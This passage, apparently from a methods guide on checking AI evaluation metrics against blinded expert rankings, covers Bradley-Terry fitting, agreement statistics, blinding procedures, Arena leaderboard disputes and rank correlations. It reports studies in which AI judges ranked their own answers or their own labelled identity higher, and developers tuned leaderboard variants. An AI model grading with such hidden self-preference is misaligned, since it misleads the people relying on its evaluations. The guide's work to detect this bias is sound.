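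The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of models. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) used language models as judges, and each judge made 173,250 comparisons to cover every pairing of 22 models on 750 prompts. Comparing each model only with one fixed "anchor" model took 16,500. A small human study can instead arrange the answers in a ring and compare each with its two neighbors. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) did this with six answers, which gave 6 pairs per prompt instead of 15. With either shortcut, many pairs of models are never compared directly.

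Ties cause most of the disagreement between judges in pairwise comparisons. In that study, one judge called a tie and the other chose a winner in 63% of the disagreements, and when both judges chose a winner, they usually chose the same one. Hwang and colleagues' experts agreed on 55.0% of pairs, or 82.9% if a tie against a clear choice counted as half an agreement. The instructions should therefore define how small a difference counts as a tie. Pairwise choices also measure only relative quality, so the top-ranked of six models may still be bad.

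### From pairwise choices to a ranking

The usual way to turn pairwise choices into a ranking is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each AI model $i$ a positive strength $p_i$ and assumes that

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}$$

so a model of strength 3 should beat a model of strength 1 three times in four. Fitting means finding the strengths at which each model's expected number of wins equals its actual number, $W_i$:

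$$W_i = \sum_{j \neq i} n_{ij}\,\frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}$$

where $n_{ij}$ is the number of comparisons between $i$ and $j$. Suppose that experts compared three models, K, L and M, with these invented results:

| Pair | Comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| K and L | 50 | K wins 40, L wins 10 |
| L and M | 20 | L wins 12, M wins 8 |
| K and M | 7 | K wins 6, M wins 1 |

K won 46 of its 57 comparisons (81%), L won 22 of 70 (31%) and M won 9 of 27 (33%). M ranks second by win rate, although it lost to L head to head. L's rate is lower because 50 of its 70 comparisons were against K, compared with only 7 of M's 27.

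The fit corrects for this. Set every strength to 1, then repeatedly replace each one using

$$p_i \leftarrow \frac{W_i}{\sum_{j \neq i} n_{ij}/(p_i + p_j)}$$

The first round gives strengths of 1.61 for K, 0.63 for L and 0.67 for M, with M still ahead of L. The second gives 1.81, 0.58 and 0.49, which puts L ahead of M. The strengths converge to the ratio 12 : 3 : 2, so the order is K, L, M. At these strengths, L's expected wins are 50 × 3/15 + 20 × 3/5 = 22, which matches the actual number.

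If every pair of models is compared equally often, ranking by total wins gives the same order as Bradley–Terry, so the team can just count wins. The team also needs a rule for ties. *AutoDesign* (2026), in which 11 reviewers made 933 judgments of posters from four systems, counted a tie as half a win for each side. Zhao and colleagues also fitted a version of Bradley–Terry that gives ties their own probability, which is highest when the two strengths are equal.

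The model assumes that one number per AI model explains all the choices, so it can't represent a loop in which K beats L, L beats M and M beats K. Zhao and colleagues' experts contradicted themselves this way in at most 4.5% of triples. Loops are more likely when a team pools judges who care about different things, and Huebscher and colleagues found signs of them in the pooled choices on most questions. The fit also fails for an AI model that wins every comparison, because its estimated strength becomes infinite, though its place at the top is clear.

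### Measuring agreement among the judges

Before comparing the metric with the experts, the team should find out how well the experts agree with each other. Suppose that the ranking of models A to F came from three experts:

| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Expert 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Expert 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| Sum of ranks | 4 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 15 | 17 |

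Spearman's rho is 0.89 between experts 1 and 2, 0.77 between 1 and 3, and 0.43 between 2 and 3, an average of 0.70. Kendall's W summarizes the whole panel. For $m$ judges and $n$ models it is

$$W = \frac{12\,S}{m^2(n^3 - n)}$$

where $S$ is the sum of the squared distances of the rank sums from their mean. The mean here is 10.5 and $S$ is 125.5, so $W = 12 \times 125.5 / (9 \times 210) = 0.80$. Judges who ranked at random would get a W of about $1/m$ on average, which is 0.33 for three judges, so 0.80 is less impressive than it sounds. The average correlation is easier to compare between panels of different sizes.

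Krippendorff's alpha is more flexible because it works for choices, ranks or scores, even if each judge saw only some of the items. It equals $1 - D_o/D_e$, where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Moderate values are common. *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* (2026) set minimum alphas of 0.80 and 0.667 in advance, and its experts reached 0.53 and 0.49. The ranking of models can still be stable when agreement on single outputs is low, as happened in all of Song and colleagues' formats.

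Raw percentages can make agreement look better or worse than it is. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), pairs of scientists judged whether points made by human peer reviewers were correct, and they agreed 84.7% of the time. Cohen's kappa was only 0.12, which implies that they would have agreed about 83% of the time by chance. Chance agreement is this high when nearly every item gets the same verdict. Another agreement statistic, Gwet's AC1, was 0.81 for the same judgments. It helps to report the raw percentage and the share of each verdict beside any such coefficient. Agreement also depends on which models are compared. Hwang and colleagues' experts agreed on 73% of pairs when the comparison included only a top system and the weakest one, and on 55% when it included all six.

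### Combining judges who disagree

Adding up the ranks is usually enough to combine a small panel's rankings, and the sums show how firm the order is. In the example, C and D are only one point apart. Removing expert 1 makes them tie, and removing expert 2 puts D ahead of C. Removing expert 3 makes A tie with B and D tie with E. The metric swapped A with B and E with F, but the experts split two to one on both pairs, so these swaps are not clearly errors.

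It helps to collect rankings from several experts, because a validation against only one may mostly measure how well the metric matches that expert's taste. In *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026), a single reviewer's ranking of research proposals correlated at only 0.61 with the panel's average.

Some disagreement comes from carelessness, and the best way to find it is to show judges a few items twice. Zhao and colleagues' experts gave the same verdict both times on 78% to 93% of repeated pairs. A judge who often reverses an earlier verdict adds noise, as does one who misunderstood the instructions. Other disagreement reflects what people value. Hwang and colleagues found that one expert's preferences followed relevance and recall, while another gave far more weight to citations. In *EuroExec*, each grader's ranking of the answers agreed well with the same grader's scores (a Kendall's tau of 0.77),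 but two graders' rankings of the same answers agreed much less (0.34). This suggests the graders had consistent but different standards, although some may have adjusted their scores to fit a favorite.

Experts also tend to disagree more where taste matters more. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each pair of reports, and their agreement (kappa) was 0.50 for law and regulation but 0.35 for the arts.

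Clearer instructions can prevent some disagreements among judges. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) traced many disagreements to formatting, style and refusals, and a team can tell its judges how to treat each of these. If two groups of experts still want different things, averaging their rankings may produce one that neither group accepts. It's better to report each group's ranking and say which one the metric is supposed to match.

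Dropping a judge is sometimes right, but the rule for doing so always needs to be written down beforehand, because removing a dissenter automatically raises agreement. It can also remove a lot of data. Song and colleagues excluded everything that one outlying translator had worked on, which cut their Chinese–English data from 377 segments to 220. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* dropped one of six judges because that judge's agreement with the others was 0.49, compared with 0.56 among the other five. That gap is small, and the sixth judge may just have had different priorities.

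### When experts are a poor standard

All of this assumes that experts can recognize the better output, an assumption that is becoming less safe as models improve. In *Benchmarking LLM abilities on postdoc-level natural science problems* (2026), at least one model's average score beat the expert reference on 7 of 12 research tasks, including the classification of supernovae. People can often judge work they couldn't have produced, but a team can't take that ability for granted on such tasks. If the metric and the experts disagree there, the experts may be wrong.

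Elsewhere experts still seem well ahead. On a sample of 33 *EuroExec* questions, expert-written answers met the passing standard 92.4% of the time, while the best model, Fable 5, met it 56.9% of the time on the full set. The comparison favors the experts, because each answer was written by the person who wrote the question and its checklist. The project also kept only questions on which another AI model did poorly. The gap is probably too large for these advantages to explain all of it.

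Long answers are hard to judge, even for experts who know more than the models. The answers in *EuroExec* averaged about 7,500 words, and grading six of them took around five hours. Few validations can fund that much expert time, and experts in a hurry will judge what they can see quickly, such as structure and tone. Huebscher and colleagues found that models gave polished, knowledgeable answers in which 10% to 25% of the references were invented, which a judge who doesn't open the references will miss. Presentation can also outweigh substance. In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026), participants rated human and AI annotations about equally accurate, but 43.9% preferred the AI's and only 23.4% the human's, largely for style and structure.

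It is best to replace opinion with a verified outcome where one exists, such as whether the program ran or the forecast came true. *RehearsalBench* (2026), which tests how well models predict the effects of changes in a company, compared its ranking of 12 models with their success at predicting the effects of real changes and found a Spearman's rho of 0.92. Crowd votes on the LMArena leaderboard ordered 60% of the model pairs correctly, fewer than the models' prices did (67%). The outcomes were also a noisy standard, since the models' scores on the real changes didn't differ significantly overall (p = 0.07).

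When no outcome is available, judges can work from a reference solution. The raters in *Response drift across frontier large language models* compared each answer with one that experts had validated. Each person rated 620 answers over two to four weeks, with at most 60 in a session to limit fatigue. Judges can also use a checklist. *EuroExec*'s graders agreed more when they used one (a tau of 0.43) than when they ranked answers by preference (0.34). But judges may repeat a mistake in the reference, or mark down a correct answer that takes an unexpected approach.

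Extra time helps if the experts use it to check the outputs, so the instructions should tell them to run the code or open the sources. If checking whole outputs would take too long, they can check a random sample of claims from each model. If they can't check correctness at all, they can still rank the models on a quality they can see, such as clarity, and the team can validate its metric as a measure of that quality only.

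## Hiding which model is which

Blinding means hiding from judges which model wrote each answer. Experts who know the model can be swayed by its reputation, and perhaps by its price and published test scores. They may forgive a weak paragraph from a famous model more readily than the same paragraph from an obscure one.

Without blinding, a metric can look better than it is. Suppose there are three pairs of equally good models, and the experts and the metric both rank the pairs correctly relative to each other. If the experts judge blind, they and the metric will order the two models within a pair the same way only half the time, by chance, and Spearman's rho will average 0.91. If the experts instead see the names and settle every close call in favor of the better-known model, and the metric is an AI judge with the same bias, they will agree on all three pairs and rho will be 1, though neither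 has become better at recognizing quality.

A metric that resembles a public benchmark will tend to match experts who remember the public leaderboard, even if the metric doesn't use the models' names. If the metric doesn't track reputation, the experts' bias pulls their ranking away from it and makes the metric look worse than it is.

### What a label does to a judgment

The clearest evidence comes from experiments that change only the label on a text. In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) took 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a book that retells one anecdote in 99 styles, and had GPT-4 write another version of each. 556 people and 13 language models chose which of the two versions fitted the style better. Some saw no authors' names, some the true names, and some the names swapped, so that GPT-4's version was labelled as Queneau's. The table shows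 how often they chose GPT-4's version.

| Judges | No names | True names | Swapped names |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% |
| Language models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% |

Swapping the names moved people's choices by 13.7 percentage points and the language models' choices by 34.3. Queneau's fame might explain part of these shifts, but the language models showed a similar bias when the labels said only "AI-authored" and "Human-authored". Haverals and Martin didn't repeat that check with people. *Human Bias in the Face of AI* (2024) reports a similar effect for people comparing rephrased texts. The AI version's share of the score rose from 51.2% to 68.4% when it was labeled "Human Generated".

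A validation usually compares AI models with each other, so the reputation of particular models matters more than a general distaste for machine writing. In peer review, an author's reputation can sway experts. *Pandora's Box* describes an experiment in which researchers at the University of Innsbruck invited 3,300 colleagues to review an economics paper by the Nobel laureate Vernon Smith and a little-known former student, Sabiou Inoua. The invitations listed only Smith, only Inoua or nobody. Reviewers rated the paper highest when it carried Smith's name. Similarly, people rate a chatbot higher when they think it is a flagship model than when they think it is an older, weaker one, even if the model is the same and they do equally well with it.

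AI judges react to model names too. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues, 2025), ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude each wrote blog posts for the same ten titles, then judged all 30 posts. Without labels, Gemini picked its own post as the best 45.3% of the time. This fell to 11.3% with true labels and rose to 51.4% when Gemini's posts carried Claude's name. Ratings on a 0–10 scale moved much less, by at most 12% of the scale. With only ten titles, the exact sizes of these changes are uncertain.

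Newer models seem less sensitive on average. Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, had three current models mark four texts for writing quality, 10,944 times in all, changing only the filename (such as "Document_from_Claude.md"). The typical effect was 0.1 to 0.2 points out of 10, but some effects on single texts were larger. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave one text 0.75 points more when the filename credited Claude instead of a rival, and another text 0.56 points less. These shifts are sizable, since its average marks for the best and worst texts were only 1.9 points apart. Averaging over many items would cancel much of this text-specific bias, but it would leave any bias that always favors the same name.

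Some experiments have found that source labels hardly affect AI judges. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025), Mistral had the strongest bias against statements attributed to a language model, and it lowered its agreement by just 0.85%. Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, asked 505 people and three language models to assess comments containing logical fallacies, and found that source labels swayed mainly the people. Fallacies are more clear-cut than literary style, which may be why the labels affected the AI judges less. A team can't know beforehand how much labels will affect judgments on its own task, and blinding takes little effort.

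### Running a blinded comparison

The team first finds someone outside the study to keep the key, the list that matches codes to models. This person assigns the codes at random and checks that they don't hint at quality or release date. Codes like "K7" and "R2" are safe, but numbering the models from oldest to newest would show the experts which ones are newer.

All the models answer the same prompts with the same instructions, tools and length limits. It's best to collect the answers through the developers' APIs, since each company's app has its own layout and features. The judges read the stored answers in one plain viewer, so they can't recognize a model by its app's layout or its response time.

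Next, the key holder, or someone else who won't be judging, removes anything that names the model outright. Models sometimes introduce themselves, mention their developer or give the date when their training data ends. A program can search every answer for such phrases and replace them with a neutral marker, and a person should check the result. As Popov's experiment illustrates, the team should also clean filenames and other metadata. The team should drop any question that asks a model about itself.

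Order also affects judgments. An average answer looks better after a terrible one, and judges tire toward the end of a session. Saraf and colleagues cite earlier work in which changing the order of the answers was enough to make weaker models beat stronger ones in the eyes of an AI judge. Shuffling the answers separately for each judge and item prevents this from always helping the same model. With few judges, though, chance may still put one model first too often, and the team can balance the orders deliberately. For six models, these six orders work well:

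| Order | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | F | C | E | D |
| 2 | B | C | A | D | F | E |
| 3 | C | D | B | E | A | F |
| 4 | D | E | C | F | B | A |
| 5 | E | F | D | A | C | B |
| 6 | F | A | E | B | D | C |

Across the set of orders, each model appears once in every position and directly follows every other model exactly once, so no model always benefits from following a weak one. The team uses each order equally often and assigns the orders to items at random. For pairwise choices, showing each model on the left half the time is enough. An AI judge can judge every pair twice, once in each order.

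The judges must not see the metric's scores, and the team should freeze the metric before anyone reveals the human ranking. Once the judges have submitted their final rankings, the key holder can reveal which model is which.

### Fresh codes, constant codes and a hidden duplicate

The key holder can give each model a new code for every item or one code for the whole study. New codes are safer when experts judge single answers, because they limit the effect of a bad or revealing answer to one item. If a model is "K7" throughout, a judge who finds an invented reference in its first answer may distrust its next forty, including the good ones. And if one answer reveals which model K7 is, the judge knows for the rest of the study.

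Each model needs a constant code when experts use it for days before ranking it as a whole, because they can't judge its reliability without knowing that it's the same model each day. This makes the blinding easier to break, since one slip identifies the model for the rest of the study and long use gives experts many chances to notice patterns in its output. The team can reduce the risk by giving each expert a different set of codes, so that experts who talk to each other can't combine their guesses about a code. It should also give every model the same interface and response delay.

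A hidden duplicate is an easy way to check for noise in the rankings. The key holder enters one model under two codes without telling anyone, so any difference between the two must come from the judges or from chance variation in the answers. If an expert ranks them second and fifth out of seven, a three-place gap between two other models may also be noise.

The duplicate should be a middling model, since even a careless judge would probably rank both copies of an outstanding one at the top. It should also generate new answers under its second code, because judges would notice two identical texts. One judge ranking the two codes next to each other is weak evidence of consistency, since with seven codes this happens by luck 29% of the time. Three independent judges would all do so by luck only about 2% of the time. Before computing the correlation with the metric, the team deletes one of the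 two codes, chosen in advance by a coin flip, and renumbers the remaining ranks.

### Recognizable style

Even when a code replaces a model's name, the writing may still reveal which model it is. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (Sun, Yin and colleagues, 2025) collected 11,000 answers from each of five chat models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and trained a classifier on 10,000 from each. The classifier identified the correct model for 97.1% of the remaining answers, compared with 20% for guessing.

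Limiting the length and formatting of answers did little to hide which model wrote them. In a test with four smaller open models, the classifier was right 96.3% of the time on ordinary answers, 93.0% when the models were told to write one short paragraph, and 91.4% when they were told not to use lists, bold type or other formatting. Shuffling the words of each answer barely lowered the accuracy, so the classifier could identify models largely by their word choice. Accuracy also stayed above 90% when another model had rephrased or translated the answers. Models from one family were harder to tell apart, but among four sizes of Qwen2.5 the classifier still picked the right one 59.8% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

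A model's choice of ideas can also reveal its identity. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) asked ten models to pick 20 out of 200 ready-written story elements. Although the models wrote no prose, a simple classifier identified the model from its selection 50.7% of the time, five times the rate for guessing.

These figures don't show how often an expert would recognize a model, since no expert has studied 10,000 labeled answers from each one. People can be poor at a similar task, identifying a paper's author. Gloire and Mitra (2026), in *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, gave 20 machine-learning researchers the titles and abstracts of recent papers and five possible authors for each. The researchers ranked the true author first only 11% of the time, which is worse than guessing, while a language model did so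 42% of the time. But an abstract offers few clues. Someone who uses the same chatbot every day knows the phrases it uses often, as the *CLINB* panel may have known Gemini's.

Having another model rewrite every answer in one voice to remove differences in style is rarely a good idea. Sun and colleagues' results suggest that traces of the original model would remain. The rewriting model might also fix a muddled explanation or add an error, so the experts would partly be judging its work.

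How much formatting to remove depends on the capability being measured. If the metric is supposed to measure how clearly a model explains things, the experts should judge structure and phrasing too, so the answers should stay as they are. If it's supposed to measure whether a chemical synthesis would work, headings and emoji only distract, and a program can remove them from every answer without loss. In unclear cases, the team can have experts judge some items both with and without the formatting. If the two rankings differ, the one based on the original answers should normally count, because those are what users see.

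### Testing the blind

Codes may fail to hide which model is which, so the team should check whether they worked. After the judges submit their rankings, and before the key holder reveals anything, each judge guesses which model was behind each code and gives a reason.

Suppose 12 judges each match six codes to six names, making 72 guesses in total. A judge guessing at random gets one right on average, so the expected total is 12. The judges get 25. One judge's guesses are not independent of each other. For example, a judge who uses each name once and gets five right must also get the sixth right. Allowing for this, luck would produce 25 or more correct guesses in about one in 1,500 studies, compared with about one in 6,000 if all the guesses were independent. The blind therefore clearly failed to some extent.

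The total number of correct guesses doesn't show how many judges recognized the models. Two judges might have recognized all six, while the other ten got 13 right out of 60, close to the 10 expected by chance. In that case, the team can recompute the expert ranking without those two judges. If the ranking stays the same, their knowledge probably did little harm. Correct guesses are even less independent when judges guess the source of many separate answers, because one correct hunch about a phrase that a model often uses may produce a dozen correct guesses.

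Clinical trials face the same problem with patients who work out whether they received the drug or the placebo. Researchers there often use Bang's blinding index, which the biostatistician Heejung Bang and colleagues introduced in 2004. In its simplest form, it is

$$\text{BI} = \frac{\text{correct guesses} - \text{wrong guesses}}{\text{all answers, including "don't know"}}$$

An index of 0 fits random guessing, 1 means everyone guessed correctly, and −1 means everyone guessed wrongly. Researchers compute it separately for each group. If 100 patients took the drug and 60 of them guess "drug", 20 guess "placebo" and 20 don't know, the index for that group is 0.4. If 45 of the 100 placebo patients guess "drug", 35 guess "placebo" and 20 don't know, theirs is −0.1. A single figure for the whole trial would hide this difference. It would also hide the case in which every patient guesses "drug"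 out of hope, which gives 1 in the drug group and −1 in the placebo group even though no patient knows which treatment they received.

With six models, random guesses are wrong five times as often as they are right, so each wrong guess should count only a fifth as much. For $k$ models and $n$ answers, the adapted index is

$$\text{BI}_k = \frac{\text{correct} - \text{wrong}/(k-1)}{n}$$

The judges' 25 correct and 47 wrong guesses give an index of (25 − 47/5)/72 = 0.22. As in a trial, the index is more useful when calculated separately for each model. If 10 of the 12 judges identified model A, its index is 0.80. The other five models together, with 15 correct guesses out of 60, have an index of 0.10. In that case A has a recognizable style, and the team should check whether the judges who identified it ranked it differently from those who didn't.

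A high blinding index doesn't prove that judges recognized the models, because they can also guess correctly from quality. In a drug trial, a patient who recovers will often guess that they received the drug. Similarly, an expert who thinks K7 gave the best answers will often guess that it is the most famous model. The reasons judges give for their guesses help distinguish the two cases. A judge who says "it always opens with that phrase" may have known the model while ranking it, while one who says "it was the best" may only have guessed from quality.

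### Anonymous voting on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena (later renamed LMArena and then, in January 2026, Arena) uses blinding on a very large scale. The site names the two models only after a visitor has voted, and it discards votes from conversations in which a model reveals its identity.

Developers know which models they have entered, even though the voters don't. They can test unreleased models under code names, as OpenAI did in 2024 when a version of GPT-4o appeared as "im-also-a-good-gpt2-chatbot". Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that this practice favored a few large companies, and counted 27 private variants from Meta in the lead-up to its Llama 4 release. If a developer tests many variants and publishes only the best score, that score is partly due to luck. Singh and colleagues showed this by entering two identical copies of one model, which received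 different ratings. They also found that large developers received far more of the voting data, which can help them train models to please the voters.

The site's operators replied that its testing policy was public and open to every developer. They disputed some of the figures, including the share of open models, and said that any advantage from picking a lucky variant was small and would fade as the released model collected new votes. The last point is a fair answer to the worry about luck, but it doesn't help if a developer tunes a special version for the voters. In April 2025, Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 that reached second place, and the released version later ranked far lower.

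Blinding the judges can't make up for letting a developer choose which model version they see. A team running its own validation avoids this problem by fixing the exact versions in advance. It also knows who its judges are, whereas a public site can't fully prevent people who recognize a model's style from voting for it on purpose.

### Another meaning of "double-blind"

In a double-blind medical trial, usually neither the patients nor the people treating and assessing them know who received which treatment. Google DeepMind used the term differently in August 2026. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a test in which the evaluators couldn't see the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and Google couldn't see the evaluators' prompts. Both sides placed their material in a sealed computing environment that neither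 could look into.

According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google couldn't see the model's answers. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) adds that only AVERI, one of the evaluators, decrypted and graded the answers from its run.

This arrangement hides the test questions from the developer, who could otherwise train the model on them. But it doesn't stop the model's reputation from influencing the evaluators, who knew they were testing Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. A "double-blind" test in this sense may have no blind judges, so readers need to check what was hidden from whom. A validation report can avoid the confusion with a sentence such as "the judges did not know the models' names, and the metric's developers had not seen the experts' ranking".

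### When the metric uses an AI judge

A metric that relies on an AI judge needs the same precautions as the human panel, with no model names in the prompt or filenames and the answers in random order. The prompt also shouldn't tell the judge its own identity. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), models gave higher ratings to the job candidate or software that matched the identity they believed they had in 20 of 24 tests.

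These measures don't stop a model from favoring its own writing. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 medical questions from practicing doctors, then had each model rank all eight answers without names and in random order. To separate favoritism from quality, they measured bias as the average rank an answer received from the other seven models minus the rank its own model gave it. If the others place an answer fifth on average and its own model places it third, the bias is 2, and a positive value means that the model ranked its answer closer to the top than the others did.

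All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. This bias ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked its own answers at about 1.7, while the other judges ranked them at about 4.7 on average. Ansari and colleagues repeated the test on a subset of 200 questions with the models' names visible. The bias fell by 0.09 places, so hiding the names had not reduced it. Without a completed doctors' review, they could not show whose rankings were right, but the eight judges are unlikely to all have been right about their own answers.

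The judges were probably responding to features of the text that resembled their own writing. Chae and colleagues' experiment supports this. Their ten models judged selections of story elements, which contained no prose by any model. Self-preference disappeared after the analysis adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and excluded two judges that barely distinguished between selections, giving at least 81% of their ratings to two neighboring scores. But calling a selection "your own" instead of "another language model's" still raised its average score by about 0.4 points on a 7-point scale, regardless of its source. Blinding therefore removes the bias caused by such labels, but AI judges can still prefer writing that resembles their own.

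Not every model favors its own family's texts, however. Popov also had three models mark 90 texts written by language models. When the filenames were neutral, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon scored their own family's texts 0.34 and 0.55 points higher than expected, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored its family's texts 0.28 points lower. A team therefore has to test the specific judge it uses.

One simple test for self-preference is to remove the judge that belongs to a model's own family and see whether the model drops in the ranking. *AlienBench* (Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen, 2026) did this for a metric of how far models depart from Earth animals when they invent alien creatures. A panel of three AI judges, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, checks ten features of each creature, such as whether it moves on legs, and the score is the number of features that differ in kind from those of Earth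 animals. Four of the ten models tested came from the same companies as the judges. The main text reports that all four kept their rank without the related judge, but according to the appendix, three did and Claude Opus 5.5 rose from fifth to fourth. None of the four dropped in either account, so the test showed no sign of self-preference.

This is reassuring, but the test could hardly have detected a moderate bias. GPT-6 Luna was already last and couldn't fall. GPT-6 Astra was next to last and could only have fallen behind Luna, which had the same judge removed. Gemini 3.8 Flash was 0.36 points ahead of the model below it, and each judge contributes a third of the score. Google's judge could therefore have scored Gemini about a point too high out of 10 without changing its rank. Self-preference may still be small here, since judging whether a creature has legs depends less on taste than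 judging which answer is better.

Ansari and colleagues' measure is more sensitive because it compares how different judges treat the same answer and doesn't depend on the gaps between models. It needs several judges from different companies, which is a good idea anyway. It is safest to score each model only with judges from other families, provided that all the judges are about equally strict, and to report the ranking with and without each judge. Favoritism can change the results enough to matter. If it moves one model in a set of six from fourth place to second in an otherwise perfect ranking, rho falls from 1 to 0.83.

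Excluding a model's relatives won't catch every bias. It would have missed GPT-6 Luna's preference for Anthropic's models, which Han and Kim found. To find such a bias, the team has to check whether the models ranked higher by the metric than by the blinded experts come from the same developer.

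## Computing the agreement between two rankings

Once the key holder has revealed the codes, the team has two rankings of the same models and needs to measure how closely they agree. Several coefficients do this, but they give different values for the same data, so a figure like "0.87" means little unless the reader knows which coefficient produced it.

### Spearman's rho

Spearman's rho is the ordinary correlation coefficient, Pearson's r, computed on ranks instead of scores. If the experts give model $i$ the rank $x_i$ and the metric gives it the rank $y_i$, then

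$$\rho = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2 \, \sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

Without ties, both lists contain the same numbers from 1 to $n$, and the formula simplifies to

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6S}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $S$ is the sum of the squared differences between the two ranks. For the team's six models:

| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
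| Metric's rank | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Squared difference | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

$S$ is 4, so $\rho = 1 - 24/210 = 0.886$. That is high, although with six models some of the agreement could be due to chance. A completely reversed order would give $S = 70$ and $\rho = -1$.

Some metrics count errors, so lower scores are better. The team should reverse those scores before ranking. Taking the absolute value of the correlation afterwards would make a metric that ranks the models backwards look excellent.

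### Kendall's tau and pairwise accuracy

Kendall's tau and pairwise accuracy are both computed from pairs of models. Six models form 15 pairs, and the metric orders 13 of them as the experts do, all except A–B and E–F. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in the right order, 13/15 = 0.867. Kendall's tau subtracts the share in the wrong order, which gives (13 − 2)/15 = 0.733. Without ties, tau is always twice the pairwise accuracy minus 1 (Thompson, Mathur and colleagues, 2024, *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics*), so both measures rank competing metrics in the same order.

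The accuracy of 0.867 and the rho of 0.886 are on different scales, although they look almost equal. A random order gets half the pairs right on average, which gives an accuracy of 0.5, while its average rho and tau are 0.

Rho and tau both range from −1 to 1 but count errors differently. Tau counts how many pairs are in the wrong order, while rho squares how far each model has moved, so one large displacement lowers it more than several small ones. If the metric had instead moved A from first place to third and left the other models in order, two pairs would still be in the wrong order and tau would still be 0.733, but $S$ would be 6 and rho would fall to 0.829.

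Comparing one study's tau with another's rho can therefore make the worse metric look better. A metric with a tau of 0.73 looks slightly worse than one with a rho of 0.77. But on six models without ties, a rho of 0.77 always means three wrong pairs and a tau of 0.60, so the first metric agrees better with the experts. No exact formula converts one coefficient into the other, but a reader who has both rankings can recompute the one they need.

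### Pearson's correlation of raw scores

Ranks discard the distances between models, while Pearson's r on the raw scores keeps them. Graham and Baldwin (2014) discuss both options in *Testing for Significance of Increased Correlation with Human Judgment*. The usual case for ranks is that they limit the damage from odd absolute scores, and that people mostly want a metric to give the order of the systems. Graham and Baldwin favor r because it is more sensitive.

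Their example is a pair of translation metrics, AMBER and TerrorCat, which shared the highest rho, 0.965, on the Spanish–English systems of WMT 2012. With 12 systems, that rho corresponds to an $S$ of only 10, so both metrics ranked the systems almost exactly as humans did. Yet r was 0.881 for AMBER and 0.971 for TerrorCat. Most of this difference came from the one system that humans scored lowest.

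The example supports arguments for both coefficients. Pearson's r reflected a real difference in how the two metrics scored that system, and rho did not. But few people would need a metric to reject the worst of 12 systems, and the same sensitivity produced YiSi-2's misleading r of 0.92 on the English–German data described earlier.

Pearson's r also assumes a straight-line relation between the two sets of scores. Suppose experts score five models at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a metric gives them 40, 80, 95, 98 and 99. The two rankings match exactly, so rho is 1, but r is only 0.86 because the metric's scores bunch up near the top. That bunching matters if people will read a 3-point gain as the same improvement everywhere on the scale, but not if they only want to know which model is better.

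The team with models A to F can't use r, because its experts gave only ranks. Correlating those ranks with the metric's raw scores would assume that the experts saw equal gaps between adjacent models, which nobody has checked. A team that has scores from both sides should plot them. With six or ten models, a curve or an outlier is easy to see in a plot, and no coefficient reveals either by itself.

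### Ties

Average scores seldom tie, as *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (2025) notes, but rounding and small test sets can produce ties. In a small validation, how the analyst handles those ties can strongly affect the result.

In *EuroExec*, professionals graded six models' answers to business problems. For 32 of the questions, Arnal and colleagues also computed BLEU, with expert-written answers as the references. The ranks below come from their figures.

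| Model | Experts' mean score | Experts' rank | BLEU | BLEU rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 4.15 | 1 | 3.7 | 2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.78 | 2 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Opus 4.8 | 3.68 | 3 | 4.1 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.57 | 4 | 3.5 | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.30 | 5 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Mistral Large | 3.10 | 6 | 2.4 | 6 |

Three models tie at 3.5. They occupy third, fourth and fifth place, so each gets the average rank, 4. The shortcut formula is no longer exact, because the two lists of ranks now contain different numbers. It gives 0.714, while the full formula gives

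$$\rho = \frac{11.5}{\sqrt{17.5 \times 15.5}} = 0.698$$

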